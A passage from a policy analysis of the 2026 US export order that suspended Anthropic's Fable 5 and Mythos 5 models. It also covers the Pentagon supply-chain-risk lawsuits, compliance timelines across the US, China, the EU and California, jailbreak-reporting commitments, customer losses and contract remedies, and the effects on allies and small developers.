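The release decisions give mixed evidence of favouritism. Anthropic, which was suing the Pentagon, got a binding order, while OpenAI, which had a Pentagon contract, got a request. But Anthropic's model was already on sale, and the company had reportedly refused to withdraw it. OpenAI's first group of about 20 customers was also far smaller than the list officials had approved for Mythos. The administration let Anthropic's models back on the market within three weeks, which is hard to explain if it wanted to ruin the company.

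Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* seems right that the motive for the export order is hard to determine. Lutnick's later remark that Anthropic was "back on the right side" suggests that officials cared about the company's attitude as well as its classifiers. But there is no public evidence that a donation sped up a review, that officials gave one political party early access to a model, or that they demanded changes to a model's opinions. Keeping the partner lists secret also hurts the administration, because honest officials cannot use them to show that they treated everyone alike.

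### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

A procurement dispute is the best evidence that this administration punishes critics. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its contract restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

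Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal label followed on 3 March, and Hegseth based it on two statutes. Congress requires challenges under one of them to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which disagreed.

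| | Federal district court in San Francisco, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| **Statute behind the label** | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| **Is Anthropic a supply-chain risk under it?** | No | Yes, whatever its motives |
| **Did Anthropic get due process?** | No; officials showed no urgency that excused them from hearing the company first | Yes; the need for speed justified a hearing afterwards |
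| **Did the government retaliate for speech?** | Yes | No; it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| **Result** | Label set aside | Label upheld, by two votes to one |

In the San Francisco decision, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin wrote that the government's whole explanation was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government had also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had kept negotiating a contract with the company it portrayed as a saboteur, and that officials were discussing working with Anthropic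 on Mythos.

She relied on *Vullo* to reject the argument that a contract dispute involves no protected speech. She also cited evidence that the punishment had frightened others. In one brief, 38 people who work on AI told the court that the punishment discouraged professional debate about the technology's risks.

The D.C. Circuit started from a broader statute. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that this "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had no remote off switch, but it shapes how each new version of Claude behaves, and the Pentagon would need new versions. The majority agreed that Anthropic's AI safety advocacy was protected speech but did not think it had caused the exclusion.

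Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The statute lists manipulation alongside sabotage and malicious functions, so she read it as covering deliberate, deceptive acts and not a supplier's open enforcement of its contract. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology industry group that had supported Anthropic in court, shares her concern that the majority turned a defence against foreign spying into a way to pressure contractors.

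The two labels rested on different statutes, which explains why one was blocked and the other stayed in place, but not the disagreement about speech. That disagreement arose partly because Lin also reviewed Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott, which went far beyond the Pentagon's own purchases and came with attacks on the company's politics. Her finding of retaliation is persuasive for those actions. The narrower exclusion is a closer question, because a customer may reasonably refuse a supplier whose terms it dislikes.

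Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse thinks the full court will probably take it because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)). The label under the 2018 act remains in effect for now.

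The dispute shows that senior officials were willing to use a security power against a company they were quarrelling with, and that a judge could expose how weak their reasons were because they had to produce a record. It does not show that officials have abused release reviews. The D.C. Circuit's decision makes it harder for a developer to fight a release order, since officials may defeat a retaliation claim by pointing to any real security concern, and can hold the hearing later.

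### The case for executive discretion

Defenders of broad discretion say the government needs to move faster than ordinary procedure allows. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out an export lawyer's argument for the order against Anthropic. The lawyer argues that if a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious response is to stop access at once and argue about the technical merits later. If officials wrongly suspend a model, its customers lose some weeks of service, but if they wrongly leave it on sale, the damage could be far greater and impossible to undo.

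Officials may also know things they cannot publish, such as which foreign agency is trying to obtain a model, and they can fit their terms to the case. For example, they let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 before Fable 5 returned, which a general rule might not have allowed. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review. But he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

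These are real advantages, but most of them do not depend on secrecy or on keeping courts out.

Requiring **written reasons** would slow decisions only slightly. Lutnick had to write a letter anyway, and a law could give him a few more days to add the facts. Officials could put sensitive details in a classified annex, which the developer could often read because some of its staff may have clearance. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Officials could also still tailor their terms, because they would only have to explain why the terms suit the particular model.

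**Time limits** have a precedent in export law. Under an earlier statute, the Commerce Department could suspend a company's exports immediately to prevent an imminent violation. If the company appealed, an administrative law judge had 10 working days to make a recommendation, and the secretary had five more to issue a written decision (U.S. Code, 2000). Those three weeks are slightly longer than the order on Fable 5 lasted, so a law on AI models might need to set shorter limits.

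Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* also proposes a maximum period for pre-release reviews, with release as the default when time runs out. A difficult evaluation may need more time than the limit allows, so officials should be able to ask a court for an extension if they can describe the danger they are still investigating.

**Closed hearings** would protect classified evidence. The same export statute let the government present evidence in private at penalty hearings, with the accused company or its representative in the room (U.S. Code). The company should be there because a judge who hears only from the government has little chance of spotting a weak technical claim. Judges would still defer to officials on many security questions. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's label during the case, weighing military needs against a "relatively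 contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

Officials would lose the leverage they get from uncertainty. A developer that does not know what the government might do, or under which law, has a strong reason to agree to whatever officials ask. Some officials may value this leverage more than speed or secrecy. It may occasionally make a reluctant company fix a dangerous flaw, but it works just as well when officials are wrong about the danger.

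The main practical difficulty is that courts work slowly. Anthropic filed both its cases against the Pentagon on 9 March. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions after 17 days. The D.C. Circuit took 30 days to refuse a suspension and 200 days to decide the case, even on an expedited schedule. The export order on Fable 5 lasted only 18 days, so a right to court review would need deadlines for judges as well as officials.

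## Stability and compliance for developers and customers compared

Lawsuits take too long for most product launches, so developers mainly need to know beforehand what officials will want. The table compares what developers can learn about the US framework of August 2026 and the published rules in China, the EU and California.

| What a developer wants to know | US framework | China | EU | California |
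|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Do the rules cover this model?** | It has to ask | Yes, if it offers the model to the public | Usually clear from computing power, though the Commission can add models | Clear from computing power; revenue determines the heaviest duties |
| **What must it submit?** | Known only to companies that officials have briefed | Public documents list it | The Act and the Code list it | SB 53 lists it |
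| **How long will it wait?** | Up to 30 days, then a preview of any length | No limit; two months on average in Beijing | No wait for approval | No wait for approval |
| **What must it change?** | Unknown until officials ask | Enough to reach the pass rates, as officials judge the answers | Enough to make the risk acceptable, at first in its own judgment | Whatever its own framework requires |
| **Can officials stop sales later?** | Yes, through export law, without published criteria | Yes, in serious cases | Yes, by a reasoned request backed by fines | Not under SB 53 |

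Even published rules leave a developer unsure what it will have to change, because someone still has to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. The US framework adds uncertainty about coverage and paperwork.

In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden advised developers to start testing their models' hacking abilities, allow for 30 days of government access, and obtain security clearances for staff. The advice is sensible but hard to follow, because the threshold is secret and clearances can take much longer than a model stays at the frontier (Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months).

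Anthropic warns prospective shareholders in its prospectus that restrictions similar to those in June are possible and could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026) quotes another warning, that the company's views on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". Companies list many risks in these documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings don't show how likely another shutdown is.

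### One model, four sets of rules

Suppose an American developer with more than $500 million in revenue finishes a closed model on day 0. Training took more than 10^26 computing operations, so the EU and California rules both apply, and US officials consider the model capable enough at hacking to warrant review. The developer cooperates with them and applies to the Beijing office of China's internet regulator on the same day. The calendar follows the wording of Trump's order and assumes a 13-day preview, the same length as GPT-5.6's.

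| When | Where | Step | What sets the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| During training | EU | Notify the Commission | Rule: within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold |
| Before day 0 | US | Ask whether the model is covered | Officials; they have no deadline for answering |
| Day 0 | US | Give the government access | Developer |
| Day 0 | China | Submit test results and documents | Developer |
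| Day 30 | US | Open the model to trusted partners | Officials, within a 30-day limit that the developer cannot enforce |
| Day 30 | California | Publish the transparency report | Rule: by the time customers get the model |
| Day 43 | US and EU | Release the model to everyone | Officials, in practice |
| Day 43 | EU | Send the AI Office the Model Report or an interim version | Code of Practice: by market release |
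| About day 60 | China | Complete the filing and launch | Officials; Beijing's average is two months |
| Day 64 | EU | Send the full report, if the first was interim | Code of Practice: 15 business days after release |

Every enforceable deadline in this calendar applies to the developer. If US officials kept the model for 45 days and the preview lasted a month, general release would move to day 75. The California and EU reports would also move, because their deadlines depend on the release, but the Chinese filing would not. The public in Shanghai could therefore, in theory, get the model two weeks before the public in Chicago.

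Small choices can also change the dates. If the developer includes a European bank among its trusted partners, the model is probably on the EU market from day 30, which would make the Model Report due 13 days earlier. Levi and colleagues add that data protection authorities in the EU and UK may expect a developer to consult them first if its own assessment finds a high remaining risk to individuals.

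A harder problem arises when a developer has promised one government confidentiality and owes another disclosure. For example, US testers might find on day 20 that the model can carry out an attack on banks serious enough to count as a catastrophic risk, when the developer has agreed to keep their results secret. Ten days later, the developer has to publish a summary of its risk assessments in California. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract, but a promise made under a voluntary framework may not be a contract. The developer could try to reproduce the finding with its own tests and summarise those. If it can't, it must either break its promise or publish a summary it knows is incomplete, and California penalises materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

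The same finding would cause a problem for the developer in the EU, where it must explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. A promise to the US government does not remove that duty. But the developer submits the Model Report to officials rather than publishing it, so the two governments could agree to share the result.

China is the least realistic part of the calendar. The developer would be giving a Chinese regulator an application that describes the model's architecture and training data while US officials reviewed the same model for national security. Those officials had already objected to one of Anthropic's partners over suspected ties to China. In *The China Clause*, Zhou (2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Washington could restrict its dealings with Chinese customers and Beijing could limit access to American models. Most American developers in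 this position would probably leave China out.

A developer that applied in both countries would have to be careful about late changes. If US testers persuaded it to retrain the model on day 25, it might need a new Chinese filing, and no public rule sets how much retraining would require one.

### Checking promises that outsiders cannot read

A developer's obligations can continue after release, and someone then has to check that the developer meets them. A foreign investor that signs an agreement with CFIUS knows which agencies will monitor it and may receive a site visit. Anthropic's announcement of 30 June refers to "designated government partners" but does not identify an office that checks whether the company keeps its commitments to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

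Much of the information would have to come from Anthropic. Officials can test a new model or classifier themselves, with help from Anthropic's staff, but they cannot easily discover a jailbreak that the company has found but not reported. Anthropic also agreed to join the government's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. According to Levi and colleagues, the clearinghouse, which the Treasury was told to set up, will coordinate scanning for flaws and the distribution of repairs. Its work might reveal some misuse of a model, but it is not an audit of Anthropic.

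It is also unclear what would count as a breach, because Anthropic promised to notify officials "quickly" about "significant" jailbreaks without defining the first word in days or the second on a scale. If a researcher sent Anthropic a jailbreak on a Friday night, and the company rated it as minor and told the government the following Wednesday, officials who thought it serious could call the delay a breach. Anthropic could reply that it had no duty to report a minor jailbreak. Lutnick would settle the argument, since he reserved the power to reimpose controls. The EU Code also leaves room to argue about what makes an incident serious, but it sets reporting deadlines in days.

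Anthropic was more specific about the most severe class of jailbreaks. It said it would start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirmed that a jailbreak belonged to that class, and that it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. But Anthropic itself confirms how severe a jailbreak is, and the two sides' disagreement in June was about severity.

The company also invited researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Researchers will find more jailbreaks the harder they look, so if officials judge compliance by the number of known jailbreaks, a company with an active programme will look worse than one that discourages testing.

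### What customers lost in June

Customers had no part in the negotiations over Fable 5, although they lost the model too. Legion LegalTech, which makes software for lawyers, gave one of the most detailed accounts of the damage when it sued the government. Legion was building Fable 5 into products that draft and manage legal cases, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that the company said in its complaint that it had "lost the latest tool at the centre of its development instantaneously" and could never regain the lost ground.

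That probably overstates the harm from the shutdown itself. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, Anthropic's older models still worked, and Legion's competitors lost Fable 5 at the same moment. Legion had more reason to worry about a partial return. If Anthropic had restored the model only for Americans, Legion's Canadian developers would have stayed cut off while its competitors went back to work.

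Legion blamed the government, arguing that Anthropic had acted only under threat of enforcement. It asked the court to strike down the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026).

The shutdown also affected people who did not buy directly from Anthropic. Netlify, a web-hosting company, runs a gateway that connects its customers' software to AI models. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), a copy of Netlify's status notices, shows that Netlify warned on the morning of 13 June that requests for Fable 5 were failing. Netlify marked the incident as resolved two days later, but Fable 5 did not return until July, so the outage lasted much longer than the incident's listed duration.

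Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July and promised to bring it back to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible. Many subscribers could use up to half their weekly allowance on the model until 7 July, after which they had to use credits. The new classifier also raised more false alarms, which made the model slightly less useful for some customers.

Public evidence of financial loss is thin. Legion had an interest in making its losses sound large, and Netlify's notice gives no costs. Companies that switched to an older model had little reason to tell anyone.

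### Contracts for the next shutdown

Many customers' contracts would have given them little help. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya writes in *Who pulls the plug* (2026) that most agreements with AI providers allow the provider to suspend service to comply with regulation. Gartner, a research and consulting firm, says most business agreements did not anticipate a suspension by a government. The provider may therefore be entitled to stop the service, leaving the customer with no useful remedy under the contract.

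Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that an 18-day suspension is awkward because it falls between the short outages that contracts often compensate with credits and the very long ones that may let customers leave. They recommend a separate clause for government action, with remedies that grow as the suspension continues. A customer might first receive notice, then lower fees and help moving to another model, and finally the right to end the contract.

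They also advise customers to ask whether any export action is pending or threatened, and to require prompt notice if one begins. Such notice is worth having but would not have helped much in June. Customers would have had only about nine hours even if Anthropic had told them as soon as officials demanded the shutdown.

A plan for a substitute model is more useful. A customer can ask its supplier to show in advance that the product works with another model. Greenberg Traurig recommends tracing every piece of software that might call a restricted model, including tools that automatically switch to the newest version. Before switching, the customer should check its privacy rules, its promises to clients and any testing its industry requires. It should also record when it stopped using the old model and what replaced it.

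For some work, no substitute will be good enough. Gartner warns that this work may have to go back to people instead of a weaker model, which could require a company to keep staff who still know how to do it.

Having a second American supplier only partly protects a business from losing access. In the last days of June, Fable 5 was offline and OpenAI was offering GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies. A business can avoid a remote shutdown by running an open model on its own computers. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter, argues more broadly that open models give Americans "greater control over the technology they rely on". Nvidia has an interest in this, since it makes open models and sells chips to run them, but the point about control is right. However, the customer has to accept a less capable model and do more of the work of securing it.

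The hardest clauses to write are about who pays. Spencer Fane's lawyers want contracts to settle who bears the cost of new safeguards and whether a stricter classifier counts as a material change to the service. They also suggest that providers compensate customers for losses caused by breaking regulatory commitments. To claim that compensation, however, a customer of Anthropic would have to prove that the company broke terms the customer has never seen.

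An order based on nationality also creates a problem within the customer's business. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* raises the possibility that global law firms would have to base staff access to a tool on citizenship rather than job. A firm that did this carelessly could face a discrimination claim.

### Allied governments look for alternatives

Governments were among the affected users. The order made no exception for close allies such as Canada, Japan and the UK, although they share intelligence with the United States (The News International, *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?*, 2026). Martindale (2026) reported in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* that European and Canadian leaders worried American regulations could cut off projects without warning.

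The timing was especially awkward for the EU, which had negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency (ENISA) in early June, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. That deal was of little use once the developer's own government objected. In July the European Commission produced an action plan to strengthen Europe's ability to evaluate models and to create structured arrangements for secure access to them. The EU is also putting more money into its own technology through its Tech Sovereignty Package and its next long-term budget.

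Some European moves away from American suppliers were not responses to the shutdown. France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it was replacing the US data company Palantir with a French firm, ChapsVision, and its German counterpart also changed suppliers. The News International linked these decisions to the export order, but Palantir's software is not a frontier model, and intelligence agencies seldom choose a new supplier within a week. The UK's £500 million Sovereign AI Fund also appears to be part of an existing policy, since two days after the order Mishcon de Reya described it as already announced.

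Europe and Britain will not have an equivalent of Mythos soon, even if they spend heavily. Mishcon de Reya's lawyers wrote that no British model competed with Fable 5 and that the gap would not close quickly. The German Marshall Fund essay describes full independence as unachievable and predicts that Europe will move its national security data to home-grown systems first, while businesses keep using American ones. It also reports that Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does. Countries cut off by Washington therefore have another supplier, but using it would still leave them dependent on a foreign government.

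The essay proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over access before either side acts. The group could agree on notice periods or exemptions for allied cyber defenders, but it could do little about an order that takes effect within hours unless Washington first agreed to consult it.

### Do secret rules favour large companies?

Small developers depend on rules that have been shared with their larger competitors but not published. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to Trump in September by groups seeking publication, argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could distort the market and "entrench the use of models created by the largest AI labs". Gold reported that the White House had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its discussions.

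A large developer in those discussions learns how to submit a model, whom to call and how officials interpret the vague parts. Levi and colleagues warned that companies outside the framework might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources and becoming trusted partners. A large company can weigh these disadvantages and choose to stay out, but a small one may not have been invited.

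But the largest developers bore the direct burden in 2026. Anthropic lost its best models for 18 days, and OpenAI had to delay a general release. The framework reportedly exempts open models and probably many weaker closed ones, and smaller companies could keep selling during both interruptions. There is good evidence that officials gave large companies better information, but little evidence yet that this has increased their market share.

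The disadvantage would grow as a small company approached the frontier. It could not tell investors whether its next model would need a review, or plan its launch around a procedure it had never seen. Developers of open models also have to guess how long their exemption will last.

The usual reply is that formal rules also favour large companies. Alliance for the Future's *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption* argues that incumbents can absorb the legal costs of complex and inconsistent duties more easily than start-ups can. The group was writing about state AI laws, but the argument also applies to release reviews. A Chinese applicant needs thousands of test questions and staff to check the answers. The EU threshold depends on computing power, not revenue, so a new company that raised enough money for one large training run could face the same main duties as Google.

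Legislators can reduce compliance costs through public rules. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and China lets a business that builds on a filed model use a lighter procedure. Secrecy does not remove compliance costs, because a developer in the US framework still has to pay for testing and staff and absorb delays, in addition to meeting California and EU requirements. The framework is seven pages long, so a start-up's lawyer could read it in an hour.
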